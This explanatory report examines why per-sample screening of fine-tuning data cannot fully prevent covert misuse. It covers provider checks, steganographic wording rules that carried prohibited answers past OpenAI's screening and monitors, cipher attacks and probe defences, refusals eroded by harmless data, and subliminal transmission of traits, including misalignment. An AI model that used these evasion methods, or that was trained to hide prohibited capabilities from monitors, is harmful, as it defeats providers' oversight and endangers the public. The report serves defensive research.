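# Why screening training samples one at a time cannot fully prevent misuse of fine-tuning APIs

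## Fine-tuning APIs and the checks around them

A fine-tuning API lets a customer upload data, have an AI company train one of its models on the data, and use the result without receiving the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer this service for large language models, as do some younger firms. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to a narrow job. A malicious customer can use it to train away the refusals that the provider built in, so providers check the uploaded data, the resulting model and how customers use it. Most of these checks judge one piece of text at a time. Individually harmless texts can still teach a model something harmful when combined, so such screening alone cannot fully prevent misuse.

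### What the customer uploads and what the provider serves

The developer of a language model first trains it on a vast amount of general text, then trains it again to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Supervised fine-tuning adds another round of training on the customer's own examples. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* explains that each example demonstrates the output wanted for a given input. This report calls each example, normally a prompt with its response, a sample, and uses the same word for a single exchange with the model once it is in use. The provider's model is called the base model before fine-tuning and the tuned model afterwards.

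Suppose a home insurer wants a model to draft replies to policyholders in the firm's style. Its staff collect old letters, pair each with a good clerk's reply, and put the pairs in a text file, one per line. The file can be small. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 samples, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The insurer uploads the file, chooses a base model and a training method, and starts the job, which can take several hours on Amazon's service, according to AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*.

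During training, the model assigns a probability to the reply in each sample, given the letter that came with it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that this probability rises. Write xᵢ for the prompts, yᵢ for the responses, N for the number of samples and θ for the weights. The procedure starts from the base model's weights and lowers the average

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

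All N samples together adjust a single set of weights. The adjustment also changes how the model answers prompts that are not in the file. The insurer is paying for this, since next month's letters will differ from last year's. But it also means that nobody can predict everything the tuned model will do by reading the file line by line.

When the job finishes, the insurer receives an identifier for the tuned model and uses it to send prompts, as it would with the base model. The weights stay on the provider's machines. Both OpenAI and AWS also let a customer start a new job from a model that is already tuned, so a provider may have to keep records of several training files to know what a customer has taught a model.

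Developers fine-tune a model instead of just writing better instructions because a trained change persists without being repeated in each request, and because a small model with the right training can take over a job from a large one. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) overstates the commercial case by claiming that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour while prompting and retrieval (fetching documents and adding them to the prompt) do not, since a prompt also affects what a model does. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (AliciaFrame, 2025) gives the example of Decagon AI, which tuned GPT-4o-mini for customer-service agents and got better accuracy with shorter waits. Microsoft also reports that the property company CoStar chose a small model from the French firm Mistral for home search on its site Homes.com because it cost less and was faster to deploy. These are a seller's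 success stories and come without measurements, but the economics they describe are plausible.

### The customer as adversary

Some customers want help that the provider prohibits, such as with malware or a weapon, and find that the base model refuses. A fine-tuning customer can then change the model, whereas an ordinary user can only rephrase the request. An early policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that fine-tuning on a handful of openly harmful samples overrode many of the guardrails in the tested models, at a cost of 20 cents on OpenAI's service. Screening the training data should catch such samples, so a determined customer has a reason to disguise them. Covert fine-tuning is training a model for a prohibited use with data chosen to look acceptable.

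*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some slip bad samples into training data, some edit a model's weights directly, and some publish a tampered add-on for other people to download. An attacker using a fine-tuning API can only upload data and observe outputs. The provider controls everything else: the base model, the training procedure, the tests, the filters and the power to close the account.

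A covert fine-tuner writes both the training samples and the later prompts, which strengthens a position that looks weak on paper. Unlike a saboteur who tampers with somebody else's data and has to hope that the model misbehaves in a stranger's hands, a covert fine-tuner needs it to misbehave only for its owner, who knows what the samples were meant to teach and can word requests accordingly. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the worst case, in which the dataset looks innocuous, the model looks benign under evaluation, and dangerous capabilities appear only under conditions that the adversary knows.

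An honest customer's data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, through the same training process. But that customer has no reason to hide anything and will usually accept a repair, while an adversary learns from each rejection message and tries again.

### One job through the provider's checks

The first check comes before training, and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes it most fully. Microsoft automatically screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the job.

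In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025), a customer, quotes the error message she received when her file failed for violence, which included a heading for the numbers of the offending lines. Her organisation could not simply delete those lines, because they were essential to the classifier it was building, a program that sorts text into categories. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on deployed models, and Ayala asked whether that permission could extend to the training check.

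OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't mention screening uploaded files, but customers have had files blocked. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that jobs on small GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models stopped with an "unsafe training file" error, even though the user says the content was clean and within policy. Another participant says OpenAI accepted a dataset and then blocked it a month later. Outsiders can't verify that the data were clean, but the complaints illustrate a trade-off that providers face. Lowering the threshold for a flag generally raises both the detection rate (the share of harmful cases flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). A lower threshold therefore makes a check more likely to wrongly flag, for example, an insurer's file full of house fires and injured tenants.

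The next check comes after training and before the customer can deploy the model. OpenAI assesses the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, propaganda and "illicit" advice (instructions for illegal acts). Each category has a fixed pass threshold. If too many examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the tuned model and scores the answers for the same harms as in the data screen. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, and the service records only whether the model is deployable.

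Neither list has a heading for biological weapons or malicious code. OpenAI's "illicit" category presumably covers much of both. Working malware is harder to place under Microsoft's headings, at least as that page describes them, and a provider worried about severe misuse would want to test for it explicitly. The choice of questions matters even more than the headings, because this kind of test can reveal only the behavior its questions elicit.

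The test itself also changes. The user who started the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had retrained a model on an old dataset with the same settings. The new model failed the safety evaluations, though the earlier one had passed. The data concerned harmless plans for analysing data. A reply in the thread said an OpenAI update had fixed the problem. So a pass or a failure depends partly on the version of the test. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

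Once the insurer's model is in service, filters examine its traffic. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and blocks the request if either exceeds the severity threshold for a category of harm. These settings are configurable, unlike those of the pre-deployment test. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* refers developers to the safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring that the company applies. OpenAI also offers a free moderation service for developers who want to add their own screening. Usage monitoring is the general term for checking how customers use a deployed model, whether one exchange at a time or across an account's history.

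### How the other services differ

Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its platform for models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of June 2026, AWS "may" run automated classifiers on prompts and answers, including those of models that customers have tuned on Bedrock, but it does not commit to doing so. AWS also automatically tests the responses of tuned models. If they conflict with the model developer's terms, the fine-tuning job can fail, and the customer may still have to pay for it.

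At that time AWS said that no human reviewed any part of the process and that it did not store prompts or answers. In a later edition of the same page, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS says that for most OpenAI models it keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with exemptions for some customers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. The later edition does not mention tuned models, so it is unclear whether these retention rules apply to them.

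On Google's platform, the customer points the service to a dataset in cloud storage and starts the job. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional step that uses a separate validation dataset to measure how well the model is learning its task during training. A model tuned for a prohibited task could do very well on this measure. For models in use, Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends several layers of protection against harmful content and other risks.

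Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, gives customers more control over training. Its service Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025. Customers write their training procedure as a simple script, which Tinker runs across many processors, and they can send test prompts to the model during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the provider of such a service waited until training finished to test a model, the customer would already have been able to use it.

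Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content by automated or manual review. Customers are responsible for their own datasets and agree to a policy against unlawful or harmful uses. The terms also let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have tuned, so part of Tinker falls outside the strict definition of a fine-tuning API. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, and published the full weights on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

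Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it on private hardware, where the provider cannot screen the data. The provider then has to rely mostly on the licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids using the weights to help create mass-casualty weapons or malicious code, and forbids removing the model's safeguards for prohibited uses. These terms give the company grounds to act against an offender it can identify, but they don't block the training itself. Checks on fine-tuning therefore matter most for closed models, whose owners never release the weights and so control the only place where customers can train them.

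### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to the June 2026 version of *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it closed the service to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

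Existing tuned models stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure on that page. Its general policy there allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI does not cite that provision in the fine-tuning entry, and the last restriction comes eight months after the first. Nothing in the timetable suggests that OpenAI was admitting its checks had failed. A customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* speculated that the motive might be to save money.

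### What makes a check pointwise

Pointwise detection is any check that classifies each training sample on its own. Formally, it is a function f(x, y) that takes one prompt x and one response y and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Dataset-level detection looks for patterns across many samples, so the result for one sample can depend on the others in the file.

Microsoft's filters on prompts and answers fit the first definition. Its data screen seems to fit it too, since the error message includes line numbers. OpenAI does not publish how its screen determines that a file is unsafe, and an "unsafe training file" message could come from either kind of check. Amazon's monitoring is a mixed case because it looks for recurring behaviour, which no single exchange can show, but uses the scores that classifiers gave to the content.

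The test of the tuned model looks at first as if it belonged elsewhere, since it ends in one decision about a whole model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* nonetheless classes it as pointwise, together with data filtering and moderation during use. The grader marks each answer separately, and the provider then compares the number of failures with a threshold. A data screen that tolerates a few bad lines works the same way. In both cases the provider acts when

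Σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) > k,

where k is the number of flagged samples it will accept. Adding up verdicts helps against a customer whose samples are often mildly suspect. It does nothing about samples that each pass. If f returns 0 for every one of them, the total is 0, however many there are and whatever they teach in combination.

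## Why judging samples one at a time has a limit

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that a better f, even one that judges each sample more carefully or with more knowledge of weapons and malware, cannot fully close the gap. An adversary can assemble a file in which every sample really is harmless, so flagging any one of them would be a mistake. Each later exchange with the tuned model can also be harmless on its own. The danger comes from how the samples relate to one another, which cannot be seen in any single sample.

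An early version of the paper had a broader title, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*. The published title is more accurate because the argument leaves open how much a provider can learn by examining many samples together.

### The two premises

A harmless request can contain harmful text. A social network's moderators may ask a model whether a post is a threat, a court interpreter may need a blackmail letter translated, and a home insurer may need a reply to a policyholder's letter describing how an arsonist started the fire. The prompts include harmful text, but the right response (a label, a translation or a polite acknowledgement) does not help anyone commit a crime.

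Ayala, the Microsoft customer whose classifier data was rejected, had a need of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, allows for such needs. Under the 2024 version, which Davies and colleagues gave to their own monitors, a model should not refuse to translate, summarise or classify material the user supplies, even where other rules would forbid the content.

The argument also depends on models having several ordinary ways to answer the same request, which they do. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same prompt can therefore produce "We have received your claim" one time and "Thank you for your letter" another.

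These premises leave room for a hidden signal. The responses in a file can vary in wording, as ordinary responses do, while the choice of wording follows a rule that only the customer knows. The model can learn this rule from the file. If the rule links wording to dangerous knowledge, the tuned model can convey that knowledge through replies that look routine. According to Davies and colleagues, an adversary can collect all the samples from the model before tuning it. A check that flagged these samples would also flag the normal output of the provider's own model.

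They consider this a diffuse threat, meaning a series of actions or data points that are each benign but add up to an unacceptable result. They compare it to a large codebase where someone plants many subtle flaws that cause a security failure only in combination. They argue that such threats favour the attacker because finding them takes expensive auditing and tends to raise false alarms.

### How ordinary wording carries information

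Suppose a clerk at an insurer ends each letter with "Yours sincerely", "Kind regards", "Best wishes" or "With thanks", and has privately agreed with a colleague that each closing stands for a different regional office. The colleague can tell from the closing which office will handle the claim, but anyone else who reads the letter sees only a polite phrase.

Information theory measures the capacity of such a choice by its entropy. For options with probabilities p₁ to p_k, the entropy in bits is

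H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which comes to log₂ k when all k options are equally likely. Four closings can therefore carry 2 bits, enough to single out one of four offices, and 16 closings could carry 4. Uneven habits lower the capacity. If clerks normally use the four closings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a signal that keeps to those proportions can carry at most 1.75 bits per letter.

The theory of steganography, the study of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones, supports this way of counting. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method, valid for a broad class of sources, in which the number of hidden bits per text approaches the entropy of the source. The texts have exactly the same probabilities as they would without a hidden message.

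Nor does the hidden choice make a text look odd to the base model. The usual measure of oddness is perplexity. If a response has T tokens, and the base model gives the t-th token the probability p_t in view of everything before it, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p_t).

A response to which the model assigns probability 1 has a perplexity of 1. If a 16-token sentence is certain except for one choice among four equally likely words, that choice adds 2 bits, and all four versions have the same low perplexity of 2^(2/16), or about 1.09. A perplexity filter that admits one version therefore admits all four, and the choice between them still carries 2 bits.

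That is very little information. A long answer would take many exchanges, which gives a provider that monitors usage over time something to count.

### A bound on the detection rate

The following bound illustrates how much a pointwise check could catch under these conditions. It was worked out for this report and is not a result from Davies and colleagues.

Let P(x) be the share of ordinary harmless traffic that has the prompt x, and P(y | x) the probability of the response y among harmless responses to that prompt. The false positive rate of a check f, written α, is the share of this traffic that it flags:

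α = Σₓ P(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) · f(x, y).

A covert file uses prompts in the same proportions, but a hidden rule g now picks the response to each prompt. Suppose that every response the rule picks is reasonably common, with a probability of at least c among the harmless ones. The detection rate per sample, β, is then

β = Σₓ P(x) · f(x, g(x)).

The two rates are connected because the covert responses are also harmless responses. For any prompt, the inner sum in α includes the case in which an honest customer happened to get the response g(x). That case has a probability of at least c, and none of the other terms is negative, so the inner sum is at least c · f(x, g(x)). Averaging over all prompts gives α ≥ cβ, and therefore

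β ≤ α / c.

With four equally likely wordings, c is 1/4, so a check with a false positive rate of 0.1% can flag at most 0.4% of the covert samples. In a file of 1,000 samples, the provider should expect at most 4 flags, compared with 1 in a harmless file of the same size. The same reasoning applies to kinds of wording in long responses, where the exact text of any one letter is very improbable. The customer's rule determines the kind, such as letters that close with "Kind regards", and the letters vary as usual within that kind.

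A provider could try to use the difference between four flags and one by counting the flags in each file. If flags occur independently and the covert file's expected count is at its maximum of 4, rejecting every file with four or more flags would block about 57% of covert files and 2% of harmless ones. Longer files would make the two kinds easier to tell apart.

In practice the provider shouldn't expect this advantage. The covert file reaches its maximum only if the check flags exactly the wordings that the hidden rule picks, and a provider that doesn't know the rule can't target them. Averaged over all the rules a customer might have used with four equally likely wordings, the detection rate equals the false positive rate. Flag rates also vary among honest customers by far more than a factor of four, so the insurer's file, full of fires and injuries, could easily attract more flags than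 a covert one.

The weakest assumption is that the prompts match ordinary traffic. If some prompts are up to r times as common in the covert file as in that traffic, the limit rises to r · α / c. With r = 50 and the other figures unchanged, the check could flag up to 20% of the covert samples. A file with many prompts about explosives would stand out much more among files from insurers and estate agents than among files from moderation companies, so the strength of the check depends partly on which honest customers the provider compares the file with.

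### Evidence in the file as a whole

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats the search for hidden messages, a general form of this problem, as a hypothesis test. An inspector sees a text and must decide whether it came from the ordinary source or from one that hides information. The inspector, called the "adversary" in steganography, would be the provider here. Cachin measures the difference between the two sources by their relative entropy, which is the average amount of evidence one text gives about which source it came from, and derives from it a limit on what any inspector can detect. When the relative entropy is zero, the two sources produce the same texts with the same probabilities. *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009) concludes that nobody can then tell the texts apart.

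If the provider doesn't know the rule, a single covert sample looks like a random choice among the four ordinary wordings and provides no evidence. Knowing the rule lets the provider check whether the response is the one the rule would pick. A covert sample always matches, while a harmless one matches with probability 1/4, so each match provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of evidence.

Even a provider that knew the rule could learn little from one sample. A check that flagged every match would catch all the covert samples, but also a quarter of the harmless ones. The bound rules out a better check, and this one flags too many harmless samples to be useful as a filter. But evidence accumulates across samples, and a file of 1,000 holds up to 2,000 bits of it. The probability that every sample in a harmless file of N samples matches the rule is (1/4)ᴺ, which is less than one in a million for ten samples.

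So the provider doesn't know what to look for, and it has to search for a pattern across samples or investigate the job by other means. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* proposes fine-tuning audits, which aim to detect harmful tuning even when pointwise checks cannot. Davies and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers should concentrate on "multi-point defences".

### The test on OpenAI's service

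Davies and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Data of this kind passed the company's screening, and GPT-4o then answered 82–100% of held-out prohibited multiple-choice questions correctly, despite two monitors that the researchers had added.

The monitors were reasonably capable. Both used o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. One looked for violations of the Model Spec and the other for anything suspicious. They correctly classified 94–100% of the items in two public collections of requests that test whether a system is too quick to object. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had adjusted the monitors' instructions on the same collections. The monitors did much better against earlier attacks, which hid harmful text in an encoding, than against the newer one. They blocked 66–77% of the test questions in those earlier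 attacks.

The experiment covers a narrow case, however. All the questions were multiple choice, so the tuned model only had to indicate one of a few options the customer had already written. The researchers argue that the method extends to free text, but they did not test this and expect that the model's abilities might suffer. Their main experiments also assume that the customer already knows the correct answers to similar questions, and a customer who knows that much needs the model less.

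They also suspect that the training added nothing to GPT-4o's knowledge of the subject. They think the model had probably already computed the answer, and tuning only gave it a different way to express it. If so, the danger is limited to the knowledge already in the base model.

The monitors in the experiment kept no memory of earlier exchanges, so the result doesn't apply to a provider that reviews an account's history. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, which date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The reasoning about wording still applies, because a newer model also has more than one way to acknowledge a letter.

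Davies and colleagues do not consider this the most practical attack, and they say it adds no risk in the short term. That seems right for a service where attackers have easier ways around the checks. The result matters more for planning, because it shows that spending more on the pointwise classifier will at some point stop helping.

### Banning harmful text

A provider could reject the first premise by refusing every training sample that contains harmful text, whatever the request. That would rule out Ayala's project and most content moderation, and the insurer would have to remove the arson letters from its training data.

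The ban would also achieve less than it seems to. Davies and colleagues repeated their test without any harmful text in the training data, and GPT-4o still answered 69–97% of the prohibited questions correctly with both monitors running. In one of the two versions they tried, the training samples were no longer low-perplexity text, so a filter might have caught them. The other version used only ordinary text, and the model still answered 72–79% correctly. It applied the hidden rule to subjects that weren't in the training file, just as a model trained by an honest customer applies what it learned to new subjects.

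The provider would have to extend the ban to prompts sent to the model after fine-tuning. That would be a real obstacle to this method, since the prohibited question has to reach the model somehow. Microsoft's prompt filters already partly do this, because they respond to how severe the content is. But a strict ban would prevent honest customers from using the model to read a threat, a bug report about malware or a letter from a poisoned tenant. It would also depend on a classifier that recognises harmful text reliably, and many dangerous technical questions look like ordinary ones.

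### Tighter perplexity filters

The second premise is harder to attack. A provider could accept only responses to which the base model assigns a probability of at least t, and raise t until too few wordings remain to carry a signal. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/t different responses to a prompt can pass this filter, so each sample can carry at most log₂(1/t) hidden bits. If t is above 1/2, at most one response to each prompt can pass, so the choice of wording can't carry a hidden signal.

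Customers of a fine-tuning service also pay for departures from the base model's usual responses, because training the model on responses it would probably have given anyway teaches it almost nothing. An insurer, for example, wants the model to use the company's own phrases, policy terms and way of declining a claim, all of which the base model is less likely to produce than its usual phrasing.

A threshold on the probability of the whole response would be impractical because every long text is improbable. Filters instead use perplexity, which averages over tokens, but a great many different texts can pass the same perplexity threshold. A 200-token letter with a perplexity of 2 has a probability of 2^(−200), so as many as 2^200 different letters could pass at that level. Perplexity filters are still useful because they can catch strings that look like gibberish with little compute, but they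 cannot distinguish between two fluent sentences.

### Stronger monitors

The most natural objection is that the monitors in the experiment were not good enough, and for text that is hard to read, this is largely correct. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compares four monitors on models that had learned to answer harmful questions in an encoded form. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, separately on several honest datasets and on datasets that taught seven encodings. They measured how well each monitor judged the prompts sent to the tuned models.

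One monitor was OpenAI's moderation service, a small classifier that reads the text as written. Another was an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, instructed to watch for encoded messages. A third was the tuned model itself, which judged its own prompts. The researchers proposed a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers while it processes a prompt. The probe uses the activations h(x) at the end of the prompt x to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the prompt is to be harmful. The provider can reject prompts that score above one threshold and send those in a middle range for review.

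| Monitor | Encoded harmful prompts flagged | Accuracy on honestly tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation service | 0–0.2% | 66–99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet with instructions | 46–100% | 83–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87–99.9% | 86–99.9% |
| Probe on activations | 97–100% | 99.6–100% |

The middle column shows ranges across the seven encodings, and the right-hand column shows ranges across seven honest datasets. The test of the honest models included both ordinary and openly harmful prompts.

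The moderation service finds harmful content only if the text is legible. Claude Sonnet can decode some of the text but misses more when the encoding resembles normal prose. The tuned model has to interpret a prompt to answer it, so the prompt's meaning should be present in its activations, where the probe can detect it. The tuned model's classification of its own prompts draws on the same interpretation, but a provider can't rely on it because the customer could have trained the model to approve harmful prompts. The probe generalised poorly to encoded text when trained only on plain text, but adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it a great deal.

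The figures in the middle column don't show whether the monitors recognized harmful content or only encoding, because all the encoded test prompts were harmful. A monitor that flagged anything encoded would have scored 100%. Claude Sonnet and the self-judging model even had instructions to reject encrypted messages. A provider might not mind a monitor that rejects all encoded text, since few honest customers need to encode their messages. The researchers also did not test the probe against an adversary who knows about it and adapts.

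Davies and colleagues also found that a monitor better able to decode samples flagged more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode some samples from the earlier attacks that o1-mini could not, and it flagged many more as violations. If a provider restricts openly harmful text in prompts, an adversary has to disguise the text, and a capable monitor can find the disguise.

Reading the samples in the pointwise argument more carefully does not help, because they contain no hidden text to decode. Each is an ordinary request with an ordinary answer. The information is in which of the equally good answers the model gave, and that choice is meaningful only to someone who knows the rule. Davies and colleagues attribute the few flags their samples received to monitor mistakes. A stronger monitor would make fewer such mistakes, so it might flag these samples even less often.

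A provider could set the monitor to flag more samples without making it better at recognizing misuse. It would then flag some requests just for being unusual, and catch some covert samples that way. The bound still applies, so as long as honest customers send similar requests and get similar answers, every gain in the detection rate requires a false positive rate at least c times as large.

Probes may be an exception. The bound assumes a function f(x, y) that returns the same verdict for the same text, whichever model produced it. A probe reads the tuned model's activations, and every sample in the training file has shaped that model's weights. Two customers could send the same prompt and receive the same reply while the activations differ. The probe would then have access to traces of the whole file, even though it judges one exchange at a time.

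These experiments don't yet show whether such traces are strong enough to use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* mentions Davies and colleagues' method but leaves it for later work, so the probe's high scores are for encoded text only. A probe that only detects a dangerous subject would also react to the moderators' honest requests. To be useful here, it would have to distinguish a model that is labelling a dangerous question from one that is covertly answering it. If the base model works out the answer in both cases, as Davies and colleagues suspect, the difference in activations could be small.

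## How harmless-looking data can change a model

Screening samples one at a time works only if a sample's content reliably predicts what a model will learn from it. Experiments since 2023 show that it often doesn't. Everyday instructions can weaken a model's refusals, lists of numbers can pass one model's preferences to another, and training on flawed code can make a model hostile in conversation.

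These results often appear together in arguments about fine-tuning, but they concern different risks, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. A model can lose its safeguards by accident and answer more harmful requests. It can take on a trait, such as a preference or an attitude, from the model that wrote its training data. Or a customer can deliberately train it to give prohibited answers in replies that look acceptable, as Davies and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

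### Ordinary data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received the worst grade.

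| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt. That prompt was the same before and after tuning, so it can't explain the increase. Openly harmful samples did far more damage, but if an insurer's model went from answering almost none of these requests to answering one in six, the firm would have a problem that nobody could find by reading its training file.

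The loss was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the more vulnerable categories. A provider that tests only for Microsoft's four categories of harm could miss much of the change.

Both models are now obsolete, but some later ones have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on grade-school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Li and colleagues also found that harmless samples alone could weaken the safeguards of models already trained to follow instructions.

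Harmless data doesn't always have this effect. In a control experiment for *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary harmless data, and the average harmfulness of the answers stayed at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is a clear refusal. They also note that moderation tools flag some samples in datasets that earlier studies treated as harmless, so a few bad samples may explain part of the earlier results. They think the risk depends on which behaviour the training changes as well as on what the data contain.

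Qi and colleagues suggested that new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training a model to help may conflict with training it to refuse. Both are plausible because the training objective, L(θ), rewards only the responses in the file. If the insurer's file contains no refusals, the objective does not penalise the model for forgetting how to refuse.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that refusals depend on an internal routing mechanism, which training on harmless data disrupts. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore. Other researchers blame overly aggressive training settings, the shape of the loss function around the original weights, or a few unusual samples whose weight updates conflict with the safety training.

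If a few samples cause most of the damage, a provider could reduce it by removing them, although a filter that looks for harmful content is likely to miss them, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. If almost any further training weakens refusals, the provider has to change how it trains. Qi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, and mixing in examples of refusals cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure after training on Alpaca from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

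### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment as starting with a teacher model that has a trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researchers train a second model, the student, on those responses and then ask it about animals.

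*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher model chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed responses that referred to the trait. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits, and broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers.

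Gisler and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to what a fine-tuning customer does. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, many times each. They used OpenAI's service to train a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and trained another copy on paraphrases from a model that had no instruction about animals. A judge model rejected paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal.

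Students of the dolphin-loving teacher preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral one. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. It did not rise significantly when a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, so reading about dolphins did not alone cause the increase.

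A second judge model rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers also inspected paraphrases by hand and found no systematic drift in meaning, though they acknowledge that subtle differences may remain. These samples are still close to the worst case for a pointwise check because the prompts are harmless, the responses are accurate, and the signal seems to lie in the choice among faithful wordings. The argument about hidden wording rules depends on the same kind of choice, but in this experiment nobody designed the rule or knows what it is.

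An honest customer could cause this by accident. Suppose the insurer has the provider's model write its sample letters, with an instruction to be sceptical of claims. Even if someone removed every sceptical remark from the letters, the tuned model might still become more sceptical. Gisler and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, so this is a guess based on those experiments.

### How a student moves towards its teacher

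The usual explanation starts from the weights that teacher and student share. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be

θ_T = θ₀ + εd,

where d is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance the teacher moved to acquire its trait. If training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by δ, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

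‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d).

For a small enough update the first term is negligible, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever δ · d is positive. Suppose ε is 1 and the update has length 0.1 and a component of 0.03 along d. The squared distance still falls from 1 to 0.95, although most of the update points elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student that started from the same weights toward the teacher.

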